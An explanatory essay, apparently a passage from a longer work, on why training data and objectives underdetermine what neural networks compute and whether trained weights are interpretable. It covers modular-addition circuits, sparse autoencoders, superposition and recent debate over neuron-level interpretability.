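Suppose a model has two inputs and computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. In every training example, both inputs and the label are the same number, so (1, 1) has the label 1 and (2, 2) has the label 2. Any two weights that add up to 1 give zero loss.

| Rule | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Training loss | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
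| Take the average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A million more examples of this kind would not separate the three rules, and neither would a held-out test set from the same source, because the two inputs are equal there too. A single labelled example at (1, 0) would separate them.

A polygenic risk score predicts a trait from a person's genetic variants, and many variants occur together so often that one can stand in for another. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) built 1,000 such predictors of eye pressure, each using a different selection of the interchangeable variants. The predictors did about equally well on British people, who made up most of the training data. Their accuracy varied far more on other people, and a predictor's accuracy on the British test set was only weakly correlated with its accuracy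 on those other people (rank correlation 0.135).

The redundancy can also be harder to spot. In a textbook model of epidemics that D'Amour and colleagues use, early cases grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ measures how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.3 per day when $\beta$ is 0.5 and $D$ is 5, and also when $\beta$ is 0.4 and $D$ is 10, so both settings fit the early weeks equally well. But at the epidemic's peak, 23% of the population is infected at once under the first setting and 40% under the second.

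### Functions, algorithms and encodings

"Copy $x_1$" and "copy $x_2$" are different functions, because their outputs differ for some inputs. Two networks can also compute the same function with different algorithms. For example, you can sort a list of names by repeatedly picking the earliest remaining name, or by sorting each half and merging the halves, and both methods produce the same sorted list.

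Two networks can use the same algorithm but keep its quantities in different neurons or at different scales. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* compares them to two programmers who write breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a graph. One might use a linked list and the other a queue.

It is easy to produce different weights that give the same outputs. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias, and halving its output weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. So does reordering the neurons in a layer along with their connections, and 512 neurons have more than $10^{1166}$ possible orders. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to create less trivial variants. The method trains networks with two to six layers, and vectors of 32 to 2,048 numbers, to carry out the same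 program, which *Tracr* has compiled into weights.

More varied data can rule out some functions, as the example at (1, 0) did. But two algorithms or encodings that produce the same function get the same score on every dataset, so no amount of data can tell them apart.

### Networks that fit random labels

Networks with the same training score can perform very differently on new data, and the best-known evidence is an experiment with random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A network with about 1.65 million parameters still learned to match all of them, but it classified only 9.78% of test images correctly, no better than guessing. With the true labels and the same settings, the same kind of network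 also matched every training label, and it classified 85.75% of test images correctly.

Zhang and colleagues found similar results with a larger dataset and with images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a network matched 95.2% of more than a million random labels. They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n + d$ parameters can fit any labels on $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is about 103,000 parameters, a small fraction of the number in the networks they trained.

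In the most relevant variant, the team randomised only some of the labels, and the networks again matched every label, right or wrong. A network trained this way and one trained on the true labels both correctly classify all the images whose labels stayed correct, but they give very different answers on the remaining training images. Perfect accuracy on one set of images is therefore compatible with almost any answers on other images.

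Test errors reveal this difference because they rise with the share of random labels. The experiment shows that training scores don't determine which function a model learns, but engineers never relied on training scores alone.

Researchers have since asked why networks that can fit anything still generalise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical analysis, concludes that the learning method "does not have a simple model class, yet generalizes well". Something other than limited capacity must therefore lead training to useful solutions. Part of the answer may lie in the inputs. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training on random labels can help a network learn real labels afterwards, so the network had learned something about the images even though the labels contained no information. Under other conditions, training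 on random labels hindered that learning because the later layers had specialised in the random labels.

### Fifty networks with the same test score

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. To find out how common this is, they trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet with the same architecture and settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance events in training. They tested the classifiers on altered images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

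| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks' accuracies were spread about 24 times as widely on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a network's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Two of the networks gave different answers on 16% of ordinary test images and on about half of the ObjectNet images.

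Most of the spreads in the table are small in absolute terms, so the choice of seed may not matter to an engineer who needs a rough estimate of accuracy. It matters more for understanding how a network classifies images, because networks with almost identical scores are demonstrably different functions. The problem remained when D'Amour and colleagues repeated the test with 30 versions of a larger classifier first trained on a much bigger image collection. Accuracy varied by 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images.

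### Addition on a clock face

It is hard to tell what algorithm a network uses on photographs, but modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, is simple enough that researchers have been able to work it out. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. The network therefore worked in very different ways at two points in the same run, although its training accuracy was perfect at both.

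Nanda and colleagues found the later method in the weights. The network places each number on a circle, as a pair of values $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, with $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, called the frequency. It then combines the two inputs with formulas from school trigonometry, such as

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, it gives every candidate answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is correct. With $k = 1$, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network widens this gap by adding the scores from five frequencies. Performance fell to chance when the researchers removed these five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others instead.

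*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this method the Clock and reported that similar networks use a different one, the Pizza. On an ordinary clock face, the Clock method computes 8 + 6 by adding the angles 240° and 180° to get 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock. The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the 8 and the 6, which lies in the direction of the 7. For every pair whose sum is 2 o'clock, the halfway point falls on the line through the 1 and the 7, so the network only has to find which line the point is on.

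The Pizza method can't distinguish between sums when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock, because the halfway point is always the centre. For example, 8 and 2 have the same halfway point as 9 and 3, although the sums are 10 and 12. Networks get around this by using several circles with different frequencies. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks, which added numbers modulo 59, was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three.

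Researchers can also use the weakness to detect the method, because the score for the correct answer should shrink as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. In that network, which had fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the outputs from each circle, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. A network with ordinary, learned attention fitted the Clock better, and both networks had perfect accuracy. Many networks fitted neither description, and only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles.

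Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute this example, which had for two years been a standard case of one task with two algorithms. They examined all the neurons of one frequency together in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the disc that the Pizza method predicts. They then trained hundreds of networks and found that those with fixed attention were nearly indistinguishable from those with learned attention. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training.

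This is the stronger evidence, since it covers many more networks as well as two of the original ones, and it casts doubt on whether the Clock and the Pizza are two different algorithms. But not all the networks are alike. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also tested a design that receives the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of adding them, and its neurons formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Unlike the disc, the torus keeps track of which number came first. They count both shapes as one family because the disc is a flattened version of the torus, which is reasonable for some purposes but not others.

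Even if all the networks share an algorithm, the data don't determine how they encode it. The five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we rename every number $t$ as $2t$ modulo 113, all the sums remain true, so a network with the frequencies 9, 28, 29, 31 and 43 would perform exactly as well on the full table of sums. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* describes the common algorithm as a template that starts from a small random set of frequencies.

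Newer papers also suggest that models may learn different algorithms for the same task. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports two methods of sorting, only one of which keeps working on lists longer than those in training. A user who gave such a model only short lists would have no reason to suspect that it mattered which method the model had learned. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied networks that match opening and closing brackets. A network trained with one additional random seed reached comparable accuracy with a different circuit, in which the first layer's attention did what the second layer did in the other networks.

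### The same problem without labels

Raw text supplies far more targets than labels do, but it did not settle how BERT computes in an experiment by D'Amour and colleagues. BERT learns from unlabelled text by filling in missing words. They pre-trained it five times on the same books and encyclopaedia articles with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times on labelled tasks. On one task, deciding which person a pronoun refers to, all 100 models had accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%. But they differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about professions. The correlation between a model's associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and the pre-training seed accounted for part of the difference.

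For one kind of unsupervised learning, there is a proof that the data cannot settle it. Researchers had hoped to train models that would discover the separate factors behind a set of images, such as an object's size and its brightness, without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without further assumptions about the models and the data. Suppose size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$ are independent and both follow the standard bell curve. We can define two blends of them:

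$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The blends are also independent, and they follow the same bell curve. A model that stores the blends can convert them back into size and brightness before it draws the image, so it produces the same images with the same probabilities as a model that stores size and brightness. The two models therefore tie on every measure of how well they fit the images, as the two ways of splitting a square into clusters did. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models and found that random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

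A network trained on raw sequences can learn to represent something that the data doesn't explicitly contain. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no pictures of the board. They then trained small classifiers that could identify what was on each square from the model's activations. When they altered those activations, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

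Othello-GPT is good evidence that predicting the next token can lead a model to learn how the world works, though it is sometimes cited as evidence that it forces a model to do so. Researchers couldn't tell from the move lists or the training objective that this had happened, so they had to look inside the network. The encoding was also a surprise. Li and colleagues had looked for black and white pieces, but Neel Nanda later found that the model's simplest code marks a piece as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two codes, so both are equally good for predicting moves.

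An experiment with planets had the opposite outcome. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that learned to predict the paths of planets very accurately. Newton explained such paths with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. To test whether the model had learned anything similar, the researchers fine-tuned it on a small set of examples in which the target was the force at each point of a path. A model that already relied on Newton's law should need few examples to predict the other forces correctly. This model predicted them poorly, and when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its answers, they got a nonsensical law of force.

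A model can predict orbits without Newton's law. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and for a single planet going round a star, the ellipse gives the same path. The model's failure to learn forces from few examples shows that it did not readily extend its knowledge to them, but it doesn't show what the model computes instead.

### Does gradient descent break the tie?

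Several settings may have equally good scores, but gradient descent isn't equally likely to reach each of them. In the model with two inputs, the slopes for $w_1$ and $w_2$ are always the same because the inputs are the same, so both weights change by the same amount at every step. If both start at 0, they end at 0.5 each, and the model learns to average the inputs. Zhang and colleagues point out that gradient descent converges to a solution with small weights for linear models like this one, and an engineer who knew this could have predicted that the model would take the average.

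She would have needed to know the starting weights and the units of the inputs, though, as well as the data and the objective. If $w_1$ starts at 0.8 and $w_2$ at 0, training moves them to 0.9 and 0.1, and the model mostly copies $x_1$. If someone records $x_1$ on a scale that makes its numbers three times as large, the slope for its weight becomes three times as steep. Training from zero then produces a model that outputs 0.9 instead of 0.5 for the old point (1, 0).

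Engineers can also build a preference into the objective. Weight decay, a common technique, shrinks all the weights a little at each step. It is an exception to premise 1 because it acts on the weights directly, not only through the outputs. Nanda and colleagues found that a network trained on modular addition did not move from memorising to the general method without this kind of regularisation, and that weight decay later removed the remaining memorised answers.

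Nobody knows exactly which functions training favours in large networks. Simon and colleagues write that researchers widely believe it favours simple ones, but have characterised this bias precisely only in very specific settings. Researchers also haven't settled whether "simple" should mean small weights, short programs, small circuits or something else. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 classifiers shared an architecture and a training method, so the same bias applied to all of them, yet they still came out different. Gradient descent therefore narrows the set of possible functions, probably by a lot, but leaves more than one.

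### Do networks converge anyway?

Premise 3 would matter less if networks with good scores all tended to work in the same way. There is evidence that many do. According to Simon and colleagues, networks often learn similar representations even when they differ in seed, size or architecture, or when one learned from labels and the other did not. Image generators with different designs even produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Simon and colleagues also cite Huh and colleagues (2024), who found that as language models improve, their representations become more like those of vision models. This led to the idea that all good models are approaching one "Platonic" representation of the world.

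Studies of small networks give this some support. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, though Zhong and colleagues, using a strict test, found it in only a third of their one-layer networks. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), researchers trained the same small add-on to a network with 15 different seeds to predict brain activity. The weight changes had almost nothing in common between seeds (a similarity of 0.026, where 1 means the same direction), but the resulting changes in the predictions had a correlation of 0.934. The weights differ largely because of how such add-ons work, so the result shows different encodings of nearly the same function.

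Simon and colleagues mention a critique by Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that the apparent convergence of large models depends crucially on the choice of similarity measure. Two networks may represent the same images as most alike but differ in the distances between whole groups of images, so they would be similar by one measure and not by another. Simon and colleagues list the right measure and the range of conditions under which convergence occurs as open problems.

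Networks with similar representations may still compute in different ways. Measures of representational similarity compare which inputs each network treats as alike. Two networks could both place dogs near wolves after quite different steps, just as two different sorting algorithms can produce the same list. If networks do converge on similar representations, that would still be very useful, because what researchers learned about one network would often apply to the next. But they would know this from comparing the insides of many networks, not from the data and the objective.

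### Could a theory predict what a network learns?

The conclusion may only reflect what we don't yet know. Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. They point out that nothing about training is hidden, and that prediction is difficult only because the architecture, data, objective and update rule interact in complex ways.

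The theory already has some successes. For example, it explains why a learning rate of 0.3 made the taxi model's loss grow. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. For the taxi model with its single 2-kilometre ride, the curvature is 8, so the limit is 0.25. In a large network the curvature changes during training, typically rising to about 2 divided by the learning rate and then staying near that value. Researchers can also predict how a model's loss will fall as they add data, parameters and computing power, though nobody can yet reliably derive the exact rates of decline in advance.

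These facts describe the training process as a whole, not whether a network sorts by merging or by picking out the earliest name. For modular addition, theorists have come closer to describing the computation itself. They proved that, for one very simple kind of network, the solution that separates right from wrong answers most clearly uses every possible frequency. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* found that networks with more layers or trainable input vectors use far fewer. The prediction depended on details of the network's design that are independent of the data and the objective.

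Simon and colleagues don't promise an account of individual networks. They expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, and want it to work alongside interpretability, as physics does alongside biology. They hope for major progress on their open problems within a decade. If they are right, someone who knows the whole training recipe may one day predict much more about the resulting network. That wouldn't contradict the argument, whose conclusion covers only the data and the objective, but the conclusion would matter much less in practice.

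### The weights are not in doubt

The argument concerns what people can infer from how a network was trained. Training produces a single set of weights, which carries out one definite computation. For the model with two inputs, the data allow any pair of weights that add up to 1, but each trained copy contains one particular pair. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, anyone who reads them can see that the model relies mostly on $x_1$, and can predict its output for (1, 0) without knowing anything about its training. Nanda and colleagues did much the same for modular addition by studying the weights of one trained network. People may still explain the same weights in several ways, but the fact that the training data don't determine the weights does not by itself show that a network is impossible to read.

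## Why the trained weights are hard to read

Researchers studied the weights of a small transformer and worked out how it adds numbers modulo 113. Nobody has produced a comparable account of a large language model, although the weights of many are available. The most obvious reason is size. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that is small by current standards, has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 neurons in total, and each neuron has about 12,300 weights. A researcher who spent one minute on each neuron would need 956 eight-hour days.

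That is about four years of work, and AI agents can now do much of it. Size would therefore be manageable if every neuron had one function that a person could name. Some neurons do. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers in 2015 and 2016 found single neurons in older text networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

Several neurons can encode a concept together, while each of them also helps to encode other concepts. Geoffrey Hinton and others discussed this idea, called distributed representation, in 1986. Suppose two neurons record whether a text is in French and whether it is about food. French adds 1 to both activations. Food adds 1 to neuron A's activation and subtracts 1 from neuron B's.

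| Text | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| French sports report | 1 | 1 |
| English recipe | 1 | −1 |
| French recipe | 2 | 0 |

A later layer can recover both facts, because half the sum of the activations is 1 if the text is French, and half the difference is 1 if it is about food. But someone who looks only at neuron A sees the same activation for a French sports report and an English recipe.

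### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Most neurons in language models seemed hard to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata's essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls two results from 2023. Bricken and others at Anthropic had a person score the neurons of a one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI used a language model to explain neurons automatically, and by its most generous measure about 1.7% of them were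 interpretable.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways they can occur without it, and the French recipe is an example of one. Both neurons in that example respond to both features, but the two features don't interfere with each other. The network would need superposition to store a third feature in the same two neurons.

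### Three features in two numbers

Suppose a network has to pass on whether a picture contains a dog, a car or a boat, and has only two numbers to do it with. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, with an angle of 120 degrees between any two:

$$\text{dog} = (1,\ 0), \qquad \text{car} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad \text{boat} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The network stores a picture by adding up the directions of whatever is in it. A later layer checks for a dog by taking the dot product of the stored pair with the dog direction, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A dog scores 1 on this check, while a car or a boat scores −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. The car and boat directions overlap with the dog direction because three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular to each other. Since these overlaps are negative, a ReLU sets them to zero.

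| In the picture | Stored pair | Scores for dog, car, boat | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| dog and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Superposition works perfectly when a picture contains only one of the three features. When it contains two, their scores come out at half their proper strength, and when it contains all three, the picture looks empty. If each feature appears in 1% of pictures, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 0.03% of pictures. Storing dogs and cars exactly and ignoring boats would instead cause errors in the 1% of pictures that contain boats. Superposition makes fewer errors as long as each feature is present less than half the time.

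Larger networks have far more room for overlapping features. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.03, so a network could store many more than 1,000 rare features with little interference.

The individual numbers no longer mean anything on their own, which makes the network hard to read. The first number in the stored pair, for example, is 1 for a dog and −0.5 for a car or a boat. The three directions are also arbitrary. If we rotate the whole triangle by 40 degrees, the dot products stay the same and the network works equally well, but both numbers now respond to different mixtures of the three features. If networks really pack features like this, which features share a neuron is largely an accident of training.

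### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition has mixed the features together, researchers have to separate them before they can study them. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train on the activations of the model they want to understand. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the vector of activations $x$ at one place in the network, for every token.
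2. Turn each vector into a longer list of feature activations $f$. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, this is $f = g(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$, where $g$ is usually a ReLU and the other letters stand for weights and biases that training sets.
3. Rebuild the original vector from the list, as $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{pre}}$.
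4. Adjust the SAE's weights to lower the loss $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$. The first term measures the error in the rebuilt vector. The second is a penalty on the total activation of the features, and the engineer chooses its strength $\lambda$.
5. Collect the texts on which each feature is most active, and name the feature after what they have in common.

The SAE is trained to reproduce its input activations, so it needs no labels. It uses the reconstruction objective from the discussion of compression, but with a sparsity penalty instead of a shorter list.

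The penalty is needed because different activations can rebuild the same stored pair. Suppose the SAE has already found the three directions in the example with the dog. Activations of 1, 0 and 0 rebuild the stored pair (1, 0) exactly. So do activations of 2, 1 and 1, because the three directions add up to zero and equal amounts of them cancel out. The activations add up to 1 in the correct answer and 4 in the other, so the penalty favours the correct one.

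Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produced units that were far more readable than neurons. In 2023, researchers used one to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, SAEs worked on models with billions of parameters.

### What goes wrong

The penalty also makes the SAE's activations slightly too small. For the dog, an activation of 1 rebuilds the pair exactly, but with $\lambda$ at 0.1 the loss is lowest at 0.95.

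A worse distortion appears if dogs and cars often occur together. Representing both takes two active features, with a total activation of 2. If the SAE has room for a fourth feature, that feature can point directly at the combination, (0.5, 0.87), which reduces the total to 1. Training therefore favours a "dog and car" feature, even though it isn't one of the three features we built into the network.

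Training an SAE to use few active features also leads to a failure that researchers call absorption. An SAE may have one feature for words that begin with "s" and another for the word "snake". Since "snake" always begins with "s", the snake feature can come to represent the "s" as well, so that only one feature needs to be active instead of two. The general feature then doesn't activate on "snake". Its label would be right for almost every word, but wrong for exceptions that nobody had thought to check.

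Barez and colleagues list several other problems with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Some features are dead and never activate, while others are near copies of each other. A larger SAE may split a single feature into several narrower ones. Two SAEs trained with different random seeds can also find different features in the same model. This last problem is another case of underdetermination, since an SAE is also a trained network and its objective allows more than one solution.

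SAEs also leave out part of the original vector. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated how much worse a language model gets when researchers replace the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction. With the best SAEs of the time, the model usually predicted text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thinks many people missed this because papers reported the loss on a scale that made the damage look small. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because each further improvement takes much more computing power when the loss is already low. A reconstruction that recovers 90% of the loss can therefore still lack much of what makes a large model better than a small one.

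The estimate is two years old and SAEs have improved, but Arora and colleagues still count these uninterpretable leftovers among the drawbacks of learned features. They add that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform SAEs at tasks such as steering models.

### Was InceptionV1 tangled at all?

In October 2026, Cammarata argued that the field had adopted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the wrong reason. His main evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. Researchers had found many of the standard examples of polysemantic neurons in this model, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

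Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that engineers had since introduced to help deep networks learn. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons are easily interpretable. If the original had been hard to interpret because it had too few neurons, the new one should have been too. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The small ones had one neuron for many kinds of car, where the large ones had separate neurons for different cars, but the small ones didn't combine unrelated things in one neuron.

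Cammarata also withdraws a famous example that he helped create. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, which they took for superposition. But storing the car feature in dog neurons would be useful only if later neurons recovered it, and Cammarata now says that none do. As far as he knows, nobody has published another circuit with the right structure.

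In his view, the apparently random packing was mostly "recursive generalization", in which a neuron branches out during training from one thing to related things. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share.

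A sceptic could object that people can find something in common between almost any two things once they know what to look for. Cammarata's work partly answers this by watching neurons develop during training, when the links have to appear in the right order. The experiment is strong evidence that a shortage of neurons didn't make InceptionV1 hard to interpret. It is weaker evidence about other networks, because sorting photographs into 1,000 classes is a much narrower task than predicting any text on the web. What counts as "easily interpretable" is also partly a matter of judgement.

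### Ninety percent with one main job

Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They refer to the "poles" of neurons, and this needs a short explanation. In many current language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, the gate $u$ and a second sum $v$, and multiplies them after putting the gate through a smooth relative of ReLU:

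$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(u) \cdot v, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(u) = \frac{u}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

With $u = 2$, the gate's factor is 1.76. The activation is then 5.28 if $v$ is 3 and −5.28 if $v$ is −3. The same neuron can therefore push the residual stream in two opposite directions, and Cammarata treats each direction as a separate unit.

He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that another 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. They found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

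The jump from 1.7% to 90% reflects better tools and newer models, but also a different standard. The score depends heavily on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and a strict judge could count these as extra jobs. The tools can also be wrong. Some of this neuron's "unrelated jobs" turned out to be predictions that the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata warns against taking any single score too seriously, and says he kept the rough number because early readers felt lost without one.

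### Evidence from other teams

Arora and colleagues made the best-controlled comparison of neurons with SAE features in work that first appeared in November 2025, eleven months before Cammarata's essay. They tested how many of each are needed to reproduce Llama 3.1 8B's choice of verb form. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". They kept a small set of neurons, replaced every other neuron's activation with its average, and measured how much of this preference remained. SAE features did no better than neurons. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the preference, and removing only those neurons destroyed it.

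Earlier studies had favoured SAEs, partly because they compared SAE features with the numbers that an MLP adds to the residual stream, after the MLP has already mixed its neurons' activations together. Using the activations from just before this mixing made the sets of neurons about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's influence closed the rest of the gap. The sentences followed simple templates, so the result doesn't establish that 200 neurons would explain anything as complicated as an essay.

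Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel, so it looks polysemantic from its inputs. But in both cases it adds the word "John" to the output. An automatic description of the neuron's inputs did not mention that word.

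A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. A neuron that did one job in recipes and another in computer code would still pass this test, because the test only counts concepts added at the same time. That may be acceptable, since the context usually makes clear which job the neuron is doing, but it is a weaker property than having only one job.

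Shone and Dunlap also revisited distributed representation. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which earlier researchers had seen as a reason to give up on studying single neurons. They found that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a fact can involve many neurons and still be readable. To test a practical use, Shone and Dunlap picked out neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons beat keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

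In November, Goodfire followed Cammarata's essay with a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. So most of the weak activations that make the *Titanic* neuron harder to interpret do little for the model's predictions.

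They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. Another model used them to judge whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. When a neuron was removed, a simulation based on its description repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair. In the third test, agents could write texts that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

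The text-writing test is the most convincing because it goes beyond the passages from which the agents derived the descriptions. Random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron responds only to Colorado's weather, almost any description that mentions Colorado will still separate its passages from random ones. The simulation covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, though most have either one function or one that matters far more than the rest.

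Replying on a forum in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used. People want interpretability most for unexpected behaviour, so the descriptions should also work on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to break its safety training. The commenter suggests judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

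### Larger models use more neurons per token

Goodfire's figure of 320 neurons comes from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the team behind the forum account inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, they found the number of neurons it must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. These are their results for the four families of dense models, which have no router and use all their neurons on every token:

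| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons required falls from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needs about 20 times as many. Part of this rise may come from the 2.9% limit on the increase in loss, which leaves larger models less room in absolute terms because they start from a lower loss. That seems unlikely to explain a 20-fold increase.

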